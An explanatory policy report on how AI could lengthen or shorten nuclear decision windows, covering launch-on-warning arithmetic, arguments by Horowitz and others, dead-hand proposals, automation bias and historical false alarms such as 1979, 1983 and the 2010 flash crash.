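# AI speed, shorter decision times and the risk of escalation in nuclear crises

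## How long leaders have to decide, and where AI enters

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state learns of a nuclear attack, decides what to do and passes the order to its forces. Its central difficulty is that leaders have so little time. A ballistic missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, and a leader who wants to respond before it lands has only part of that time to decide. Armed forces are now introducing artificial intelligence (AI) into the work around that decision, from reading satellite data to picking targets in conventional war. Some analysts expect AI to give leaders more time, because machines sort information faster than staff officers can. Others expect it to leave them less time by speeding up everything else in a crisis.

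The decision window is the number of minutes a leader has to deliberate after staff have assessed a warning and before it is too late to give an order. The timings below are for the United States, whose procedure is the best documented.

### From launch to order

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's agreement. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces what would happen if a warning reached him. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to NORAD (the joint US-Canadian warning command), Strategic Command (which runs the US nuclear forces) and the Pentagon's war room. Ground radars, which have a range of about 3,000 miles, would detect an intercontinental missile later, roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from.

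The wait for radar matters because, under US procedure, analysts treat an attack as real only after two independent sources that work on different physics, such as infrared and radar, have detected it. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by Congress, lists this rule among the checks against false alarms. The rule does not bind the president, though, and Knight-Boyle notes that under severe time pressure he might order a launch before radar data were available.

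According to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, warning crews have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack. Every day they have to assess events, often civilian or military missile launches.

If the crews are confident enough, officers open an emergency conference over secure lines. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises US lawmakers, lists the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among those who would join the president, while the head of Strategic Command would explain the president's options. Those options come from a book of prepared strikes, which planners simplified after President Carter complained that it was too dense for a fast decision. Normally the call starts with junior people and then brings in senior ones,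 but in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the preceding decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them checked in. The briefing on the president's options may also shrink to 30 seconds.

Once the president has chosen, he proves his identity with a code, which takes seconds. The war room then turns his choice into a coded order and sends it, which takes about a minute by Knight-Boyle's account and a couple of minutes by Blair's. Crews can launch missiles from silos as little as two minutes after receiving the order, and Blair estimates that as many as 400 could be launched less than five minutes after the president speaks. Submarines need about 15 minutes to launch theirs, and nobody can recall either kind of missile after launch.

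### The window as a sum

The steps make a simple subtraction:

decision window = flight time − (detection + assessment + conferring) − time to carry out the order

Blair gives flight times of 30 minutes for a missile from the far side of the planet and 15 minutes for one from a submarine near the United States. The table uses his figures for assessment, the shortest briefing and launching all the silo-based missiles. The middle column assumes the crews wait for radar and then take their full three minutes.

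| Minutes | Intercontinental missile, satellite warning only | Intercontinental missile, radar confirms | Nearby submarine, satellite warning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Detection | about 0 | 10 | about 0 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Conferring (shortest briefing) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carrying out the order | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Decision window** | **21.5** | **11.5** | **6.5** |
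| Window if assessment is 1 minute faster | 22.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Window if assessment is 2 minutes faster | 23.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 |

These times are upper limits because they leave out the minutes needed to find the president, move him somewhere safe and get his advisers on the line, and there is no firm public estimate of how long that takes. They also assume that the steps happen one after another, though in practice the president might already be on the call as the radar reports came in. The submarine column has no radar version because the detection time depends on where the submarine is, but a wait of six and a half minutes would leave no time to decide.

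Published estimates are lower and vary widely. Knight-Boyle cites expert estimates of less than ten minutes. Blair gives six minutes or less for some high-threat situations. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves the president "at best 2-3 minutes" out of the thirty. Much of the disagreement is probably about how long it takes to confirm an attack and gather people, though the length of the last step is uncertain too. A 1975 RAND report in the National Security Archive's collection (2019) allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the Minuteman missiles reached high altitude. Using seven minutes instead of five lowers the middle column to 9.5, close to the usual estimate.

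On the assumption in the table, faster processing could give leaders one or two more minutes to decide. It could never add more than three, because the assessment step is only three minutes long. A launch from a nearby submarine instead of another continent leaves them fifteen minutes less. Chambers and colleagues reached much the same view without doing this calculation. They argue that flight time sets the limit and that even perfect detection would provide "only additional seconds or minutes".

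Two more minutes would add little relative to the flight time, but would lengthen a decision window of six and a half minutes by almost a third. If Lewis is right, they would nearly double the time the president has to decide.

Early-warning radars of the early Cold War gave about 15 minutes' notice, and the satellites that followed in the early 1970s made a launch before impact a more robust option, according to the National Security Archive. Faster sensing cannot bring a similar improvement for ballistic missiles now, because detecting them already takes almost no time. Chambers and colleagues judged in 2019 that existing radars and satellites were badly placed to detect and characterise cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic vehicles. Better sensors and software might therefore recover more minutes against these weapons, especially if the target were the president.

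Leaders can also gain time before a launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend better "pre-tactical warning", which means detecting an adversary's preparations so that advisers can start work while the missiles are still on the ground. AI that sifts intelligence could plausibly help with this, but warnings this early are more ambiguous. Blair describes how Strategic Command already starts the procedure before an attack is confirmed, or even before a missile has lifted off, so presidents have been notified of threats that were still unclear.

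### Launch on warning and who keeps the option

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. American sources often call it "launch under attack". The deadline in the sum exists mainly because of this option. Silos cannot move, so a president who wants to use their missiles has to launch them before the silos are hit.

A president who is willing to wait faces no such deadline if he has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. For the United States, this rests chiefly on submarines at sea, which Chambers and colleagues consider highly survivable. Second-strike capability is the main support of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Waiting is harder if the leader doubts that he,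 or the communications that carry his orders, will survive the first strike. Chambers and colleagues treat that fear as a separate source of pressure.

The United States adopted its launch-under-attack posture in 1979, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023). Official policy across several administrations has been to keep the option without relying on it. In practice, the United States may rely on the option more than that policy suggests. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that planners had built a system that pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair found exercises still applying that pressure in 2018.

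Experts disagree about whether to keep the option. Chambers and colleagues would keep it, since an attacker has less reason to strike if it cannot be sure the missiles will still be in their silos. Blair would abolish it and retire the silo missiles too. Falcone and colleagues propose a compromise: the president could issue a delayed order and cancel it if the warning proves false. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo missiles survive a first strike, which weakens the case for hurrying.

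Russia also keeps the option to launch on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) counted many hundreds of weapons on each side ready to launch within minutes. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russian territory among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. China has long kept its forces at lower readiness, but the US Defense Department, in its annual reports to Congress on Chinese military power, judges that China is moving to "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese term for launch on warning. This is an adversary's assessment, and China has published nothing comparable about its own procedures.

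### Where AI could enter

AI can enter this sequence at several points, which affect different parts of the total time. The earliest is the analysis of sensor data. US warning systems already detect and track missiles semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, the software assesses whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. This might shorten assessment a little, but the larger benefit would be a more reliable warning. A president with six minutes to decide would gain more from a reliable warning than from two extra minutes with a doubtful one.

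The next step is data fusion, which merges reports from many sensors into one picture. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop of 30 specialists, the United States already uses an older kind of AI, rule-based programs, to combine data from several command centres for early warning. Unlike newer systems, which learn from examples, these programs follow instructions that people wrote. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

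Generating options is a task for what officials call a decision-support system, software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person keeps the formal decision. In early 2018 the Pentagon approved requirements for such a system to help the president, and Chambers and colleagues reported the following year that the Air Force was leading its development. The planned system was a visual display to supplement the conference call, not a machine that proposes strikes. Ambitions have since grown. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that Strategic Command told Congress in a 2025 statement that AI was "central" to modernising data processing and decision support, with human judgement as the final authority. AI could also help draft new strike plans faster in a crisis, a task for which the shortest decision windows leave no time.

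The military use of AI has gone furthest in conventional targeting, which lies outside nuclear command and control. US forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which Agahi says greatly reduced the time that targeting required. Conventional targeting is connected to nuclear operations indirectly, through the many sensors and networks that serve both. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns that leaders may not know when AI in an adjacent system has shaped the information they receive. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command and control, but thought its arrival in adjacent systems "all but certain".

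His judgement and the workshop's are hard to reconcile unless one separates old rule-based programs from newer learning systems. With that distinction, the public record for 2026 is fairly consistent. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some efforts continued, such as in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Old equipment is part of the reason. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought much of the US nuclear network was not modern enough to run such systems. Less public information is available about other countries, and classified programmes could change the assessment for any country.

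### The commitments to human control

Governments have responded mostly with promises to keep humans in control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that Shanahan describes as nonbinding. Section 1638 of the US defense act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Of the five largest nuclear powers, only Russia has made no such statement.

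All of these concern who decides, but none sets a minimum time for the decision. They would be met whether a president had two minutes or twenty. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, Isabelle Williams writes that it is unclear what human control means if events move so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up.

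One aim of the Obama administration's 2010 review, quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was "to maximize the time available to the President". Congress returned to decision time in the defense act for 2019, but asked only for a study, which Chambers and colleagues wrote.

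## Arguments that AI speed raises or lowers the risk

Faster software inside a warning system can give a president a few more minutes at most. The main argument that AI will leave leaders with less time starts instead with conventional war. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, has been developing it since 2019, when he published the article *When Speed Kills* and a longer paper with two co-authors. There was no AI-assisted nuclear crisis to study, so this work relies on reasoning about incentives, supported by a few Cold War cases.

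### The fear of losing too quickly

According to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), armed forces want AI because machines react faster than people. An autonomous aircraft may avoid air defences better than one with a human pilot, and many small advantages of this kind could speed up a whole campaign. The leaders of a nuclear-armed state fighting an opponent that moves at this pace may fear losing the war before they have had time to think properly about nuclear weapons. They may also fear decapitation, in which the enemy kills them or cuts their communications before they can give an order.

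Leaders with these fears have reason to make their weapons quicker to use. They could adopt launch on warning, keep forces on higher alert or automate more of the launch process. They could also use pre-delegation, giving subordinates authority in advance to launch under stated conditions. Some might plan to strike first. Each of these choices leaves less time, and often fewer people, between a mistake and a nuclear launch.

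None of this requires AI in nuclear command and control. The opponent does not need nuclear weapons either, as Horowitz points out in an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). Governments' promises to keep humans in control therefore do little about the problem. Horowitz notes that a state could pre-delegate launch authority or launch on warning and still believe that humans were in control.

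Hypersonic missiles also speed up war, but Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI is different because it combines speed with a temptation to leave the judgement to the machine. Time pressure also pushes people away from slow deliberation and towards quick, intuitive thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1.

Horowitz also sets out objections, one of which is that war plans already allow for rapid defeat. Most scenarios for using nuclear weapons begin with a conventional war going badly, so planners have long thought about making decisions under stress and with little time. A state whose arsenal survives could still retaliate after losing quickly. This objection is weaker where the same communications serve conventional and nuclear forces, because a purely conventional attack could then cut leaders off from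 their nuclear weapons.

Another objection is that leaders want to keep control over escalation. Horowitz cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues in *Untied Hands* (2025) that they avoid tying their own hands. Armed forces also want weapons that work, and they test them before use. These are good reasons to doubt that many states would pre-delegate or automate a launch. They are weaker objections to the risk of launch on warning, which leaves the decision with the leader but shortens the time to make it. A leader who fears decapitation and wants to stay in control might well prefer it to the alternatives.

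Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, summarises the argument of *When Speed Kills* that fast autonomous weapons could tempt a state to strike first in a crisis, but that doubts about their reliability, and about how the enemy's weapons would respond, could discourage it. Horowitz and his co-authors observe that reacting faster may give one state more time, but that everyone may be worse off if both sides do it.

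Some scholars doubt that technology matters this much. Grauer reviewed a collection of essays whose editors argued that very few technologies have fundamentally changed international conflict. In one essay, Caitlin Talmadge found that Cold War advances in nuclear weapons, precision targeting and attacks on command systems rarely created reasons to escalate on their own, though they could accelerate pressures that came from politics. On this view, leaders turn to nuclear weapons because of what is at stake and what they believe about the enemy, regardless of the software they have.

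Talmadge's finding is a good reason not to expect AI to start a nuclear war between states that have no dispute. It is less reassuring about a crisis already under way, because a technology that speeds up escalation does the most harm when leaders have only minutes to decide. Grauer also points out that the essays mostly examine technologies one at a time, but states will use them together.

### Tracking launchers and submarines

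AI could also pressure leaders to act quickly by exposing the forces that allow them to wait. Second-strike capability depends largely on hiding missiles on mobile trucks or submarines. Software that combined satellite and drone images might track the trucks almost continuously. Sensors in narrow stretches of sea, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect submarines as they pass. A state that thought its missiles could be found might feel pressed to use them early in a crisis.

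Horowitz and colleagues reply that an attacker who can track a launcher may still fail to destroy it, because the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. The attacker also has to hit all the launchers at about the same time, while the defender uses decoys and jams the sensors. In a hypothetical attack on 20 launchers, with an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all 20 only about 36% of the time. Even at 99% per launcher, at least one would survive in about 18% of attacks, and one missile could destroy a city.

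Submarines are even harder to target. An attacker has to detect one, identify it, locate it and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and they can exchange little data while submerged. According to the paper, only China and Britain have to send their missile submarines through narrow passages to reach their main targets. China also has mobile land-based missiles that can reach the same targets.

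Many of these limits are physical, so better software alone would not remove them. Horowitz accepts that the threat would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all improved faster than most experts expect. The difficulty of a disarming strike should deter attackers, but Horowitz and his co-authors warn that a government that wrongly thought its forces were vulnerable might still raise their alert level or delegate launch authority.

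### What faster warning can buy

Horowitz suggests that AI could lower the risk by recognising a launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to deliberate. In the 2019 paper, he and his co-authors add that a clearer view of an adversary's forces could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was coming.

How much the extra time is worth depends on what leaders do with it. Here is an illustrative example, with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when there is no attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

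P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

In a million such occasions, there would be 100 attacks and about 1,000 false alarms. The system would detect 99 of the attacks, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real, even though it is very accurate.

If a second system with the same accuracy and independent errors also raises an alarm, the chance of an attack rises from 9% to about 99%. But if an AI system just rereads the first sensor's data, and any error is in that data, it will report an attack again whether or not there is one, and the chance will stay at 9%.

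Real systems may fall in between. The third row of the table assumes that when the first alarm is false, the same fault has a 1 in 10 chance of also setting off the second system. The last column shows a crisis in which the chance of an attack was already 1 in 100 before any alarm.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, calm period (1 in 10,000 beforehand) | Chance of attack, crisis (1 in 100 beforehand) |
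|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 91% |
| One alarm, and AI re-reads the same faulty data | 9% | 91% |
| Two alarms, faults sometimes shared | 49% | 99% |
| Two independent alarms | 99% | 99.99% |

Time saved by AI helps if leaders use it for an independent check, such as waiting for radar after a satellite warning, but not if they use it to view a better display of the same data. A second analysis of that data with a high confidence level could even do harm, because people might mistake it for independent confirmation.

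AI could also make the first alarm more reliable when the data are sound but people or older software would misinterpret them. In the calm-period example, reducing false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would raise the chance that a single alarm was real from 9% to about 50%.

The crisis column is more worrying because one alarm is almost enough to convince leaders who already think an attack fairly likely. Anything that raises their suspicions therefore matters as much as the sensor does. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a computer program the KGB developed to compare Soviet and American power and warn leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States wanted first-strike superiority, and the program's results then reinforced that belief. A decision-support system that works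 this way can move leaders from the calm column to the crisis column without new evidence.

Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train warning software on simulations. Horowitz counts this as a risk, but he told the Texas National Security Review that human operators also learn from simulated attacks. He thinks the software should be compared with whoever did the job before. That comparison is fair, provided the humans and the software do not fail in the same way on the same simulated data.

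### Confidence in the second strike

Horowitz mainly argues that the less confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the more risk it will take with AI. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from reacting a few minutes sooner, so it has no reason to accept unreliable automation. A state that doubts its weapons or leaders would survive an attack may decide that the same automation is worth the danger.

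Designers can usually make a warning system miss fewer attacks if they accept more false alarms. A state with secure nuclear forces can risk missing the start of an attack because it can retaliate later. Horowitz and his co-authors cite research by Lora Saalman that found Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, partly because they feared that a sudden strike could disarm China.

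American reluctance to put AI into the core of nuclear command fits the claim, as does Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon underwater drone. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States is.

The evidence is thin, though, and some of it has other explanations. Horowitz himself suggests that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their soldiers, which would fit Russia's behaviour just as well. The United States also fits the argument poorly, since it keeps the option to launch on warning despite having submarines designed to survive a first strike. A state confident in its second strike may be cautious about AI but still unwilling to wait for an attack to land before it launches.

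Horowitz acknowledges in the interview that Russia and China have worried for decades about an American strike on their leaders. If they also doubt their second-strike forces, most of the world's nuclear states could face the temptation he describes, which would make the claim less reassuring.

### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union seems to have built an automated system, Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed its leaders. According to Horowitz and colleagues, who draw on interviews with former Soviet officers, leaders would switch on the system, often called the "dead hand", in a crisis. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time,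 between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. They could then launch rockets that would broadcast launch codes to the missile silos.

Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, was designed to use automation to let leaders wait. Former officers explained that it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow their deaths. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, which would make little sense if the aim was to frighten the United States. Perimeter was still dangerous, since an error could have passed launch authority to a few officers. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it was fully deployed.

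Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that new weapons were shrinking the time the United States would have to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers had needed hours to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection altogether. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the response that fitted it and direct the launch.

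The American system would go well beyond Perimeter, the Soviet system, which waited for nuclear explosions and left the last step to officers. It would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, in effect combining launch on warning with pre-delegation to a machine. A false alarm like the one in the example could start a war with nobody able to question it.

Lowther and McGiffin considered other options: stronger second-strike forces, a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, and new deployments that would put adversaries under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control. They also admitted that AI had numerous failures, could not learn from repeated nuclear wars and might ease the time problem only "to a small degree". Their first option looks much better than the dead hand, because more survivable forces would remove the need to respond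 in six minutes, while automation would only help meet that deadline. However, the country would have to accept that it might suffer a nuclear strike before responding.

### Trust over time

Even a state with secure forces can misuse AI if its people trust it too much or too little. Horowitz expects this to change over time, in three stages:

- **Over-trust.** Enthusiasm runs ahead of what the technology can do, and users are prone to automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage for strategic stability.
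- **Under-trust.** The technology improves, but disappointment or accidents have made people wary. They may then show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's output even when it is right. An officer might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.
- **Calibration.** With experience, users learn roughly how far to trust the system.

His example of under-trust is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to the better breech-loading and repeating rifles available. He does not claim that every technology goes through all three stages, and he notes that an accident can set adoption back. A little distrust may even be useful in missile warning, because it can guard against automation bias.

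The last stage is the least plausible for nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast by seeing the next day's weather, but operators of a warning system have seen many harmless events and no nuclear attacks. Horowitz and his co-authors warned in 2019 that good performance in peacetime could lull leaders into trusting a system whose performance in a crisis was unknown. Long experience could therefore increase over-trust. Training on realistic failures would help, but it cannot give operators experience of a real attack.

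### Remedies

Some remedies are technical and inexpensive. Horowitz and colleagues recommend that warning systems report only what they have measured. In the 1983 false alarm, the Soviet system displayed the words "missile strike" when its satellites had measured only a flash. Operators take longer to interpret a report of the measurement alone, but they can see that it needs interpreting. Horowitz also wants everyone from warning crews to senior policymakers to be taught the limits of AI.

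His main proposal for relations between states is confidence-building measures, steps such as notification and information-sharing that rivals take to avoid an unintended war. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and international stability*, had already recommended them for military AI. One model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave the United States and the Soviet Union procedures for avoiding dangerous encounters between their ships. A similar agreement on autonomous systems would help states explain an accident before the other side mistook it for an attack. States could also agree to keep a human in every nuclear launch decision, which would rule out fully automatic launch systems but allow AI in early warning.

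Horowitz doubts that anyone could verify limits on automation in nuclear systems, because states will not let rivals inspect the software. His theory also suggests that the states that feel least secure are the least likely to agree to limits, because they have the most to gain from automation. If insecurity drives the risk, a state could make its rivals less likely to automate by not threatening their submarines and mobile missiles. This is not on Horowitz's list of confidence-building measures, and few armed forces would find it easy to accept.

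Reasoning about incentives is not enough to determine how much any of this would help. Leaders want both to keep control and to survive, and theory can't predict which they will put first when an attack seems minutes away. The answer also depends on the real false alarm rate and on how often two supposedly independent systems fail together, neither of which can be derived from theory.

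## What false alarms, market crashes and wartime AI use show

Past accidents give some idea of how often warning systems fail and how people react when they have only minutes. The fullest public records are of American false alarms around 1980.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

Most warnings never reach senior officers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts 3,850 calls that duty officers held to assess sensor data between January 1979 and June 1980, or about seven a day. Of these, 147 concerned possible threats to North America. Four led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a "missile attack conference", which would have included the president.

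One of the four took place on 3 October 1979, after a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

On 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's war room and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers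 could not reproduce the exact failure.

The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from their first appearance to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board. Officers dismissed the alarm because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The same computer fed the screens at all three headquarters, so the fact that they matched was not independent evidence of an attack.

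Eight minutes is five more than the three that warning crews are supposed to take. In the earlier calculation for a missile from a nearby submarine, those extra five minutes would cut the decision window from six and a half minutes to one and a half.

During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was a minute from calling the president about 2,200 incoming missiles when Odom rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely. Hart and Goldwater record an alarm at 2:26 that morning. A faulty chip had caused it by putting 2s where a message should have had zeros, which could easily have produced a figure like 2,200.

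Officers recognized the June alarm as false within minutes, partly because the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. Modern software might make errors that are harder to spot, because its output can look consistent even when it is wrong. But NORAD also used software to help fix the problem, adding programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data behind it. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's reports with the sensor data before alerting the bombers.

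A sensor error caused the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, when it reported an American missile launch and then four more. Relations with the United States were tense. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

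Petrov decided in under five minutes that the alarm was false, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, though it would have picked up real missiles some minutes later. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch.

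Petrov said he was partly guessing. His reasoning would have failed against an attack that began with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders. How close the Soviet Union came to launching is also uncertain, because Petrov had no authority to launch missiles and his superiors would have had to act on his report. Most of what is known about his thinking comes from interviews he gave years later.

Better software could probably have caught the computer fault of November 1979 in seconds. In 1983, it might have recognised that sunlight had caused the false alarm, but it could not have provided radar evidence sooner, because the radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon.

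### Two air-defence errors

Air-defence crews often have less time than warning officers, and they can fire without asking a head of state. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

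The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly tracked an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told their captain it was an Iranian fighter descending towards them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. The Navy's own investigators thought stress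 had led sailors to distort the data unconsciously. The displays added to the difficulty, because sailors had to work out from successive altitude readings whether the aircraft was climbing.

General advice to trust computers more, or less, would not have prevented both errors, because the Patriot crew trusted its system too much and the *Vincennes* crew trusted its system too little. Both crews expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly. Petrov also relied on an expectation, but he expected a real attack to be much bigger than the one his system reported. People approved firing on both the Tornado and the airliner, which suggests that human approval gives limited protection when the person has a minute or two to decide and already expects an attack.

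### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official report, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission published that September, traces the fall to one large sale in a nervous market. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program that carried out the sale followed a simple rule:

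contracts to sell each minute = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule took no account of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In a hypothetical case, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would then sell 900. If high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even though no more investors wanted to keep them. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

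The E-Mini fell 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after it reopened. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline supports its account.

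Share indices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three days before. This is more worrying than a malfunction, because each program could work as its owner intended and still contribute to a collapse that no owner wanted.

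### From flash crash to flash war

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, compared military competition to high-speed trading. Armed forces want machines that react faster than the enemy's, just as trading firms want to beat their competitors by microseconds. He warned of a flash war, a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems react to each other and escalate faster than people can intervene. Regulators can install circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too quickly, but there is no equivalent on the battlefield.

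In this respect war is more dangerous than a market. An exchange can halt all trading at once because every order passes through its computers, and it can cancel trades afterwards. No one has the power to pause both sides in a war or reverse the damage from an explosion. A government that paused its own weapons would have to trust the enemy to do the same. Falling prices also attract buyers, who eventually ended the 2010 crash, whereas an attack gives the other side reasons to retaliate.

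The analogy is much weaker for a nuclear launch, because missile flight time sets the pace and people still make the decisions. The 1979 and 1983 alarms unfolded over minutes, which gave people time to look at other evidence or think.

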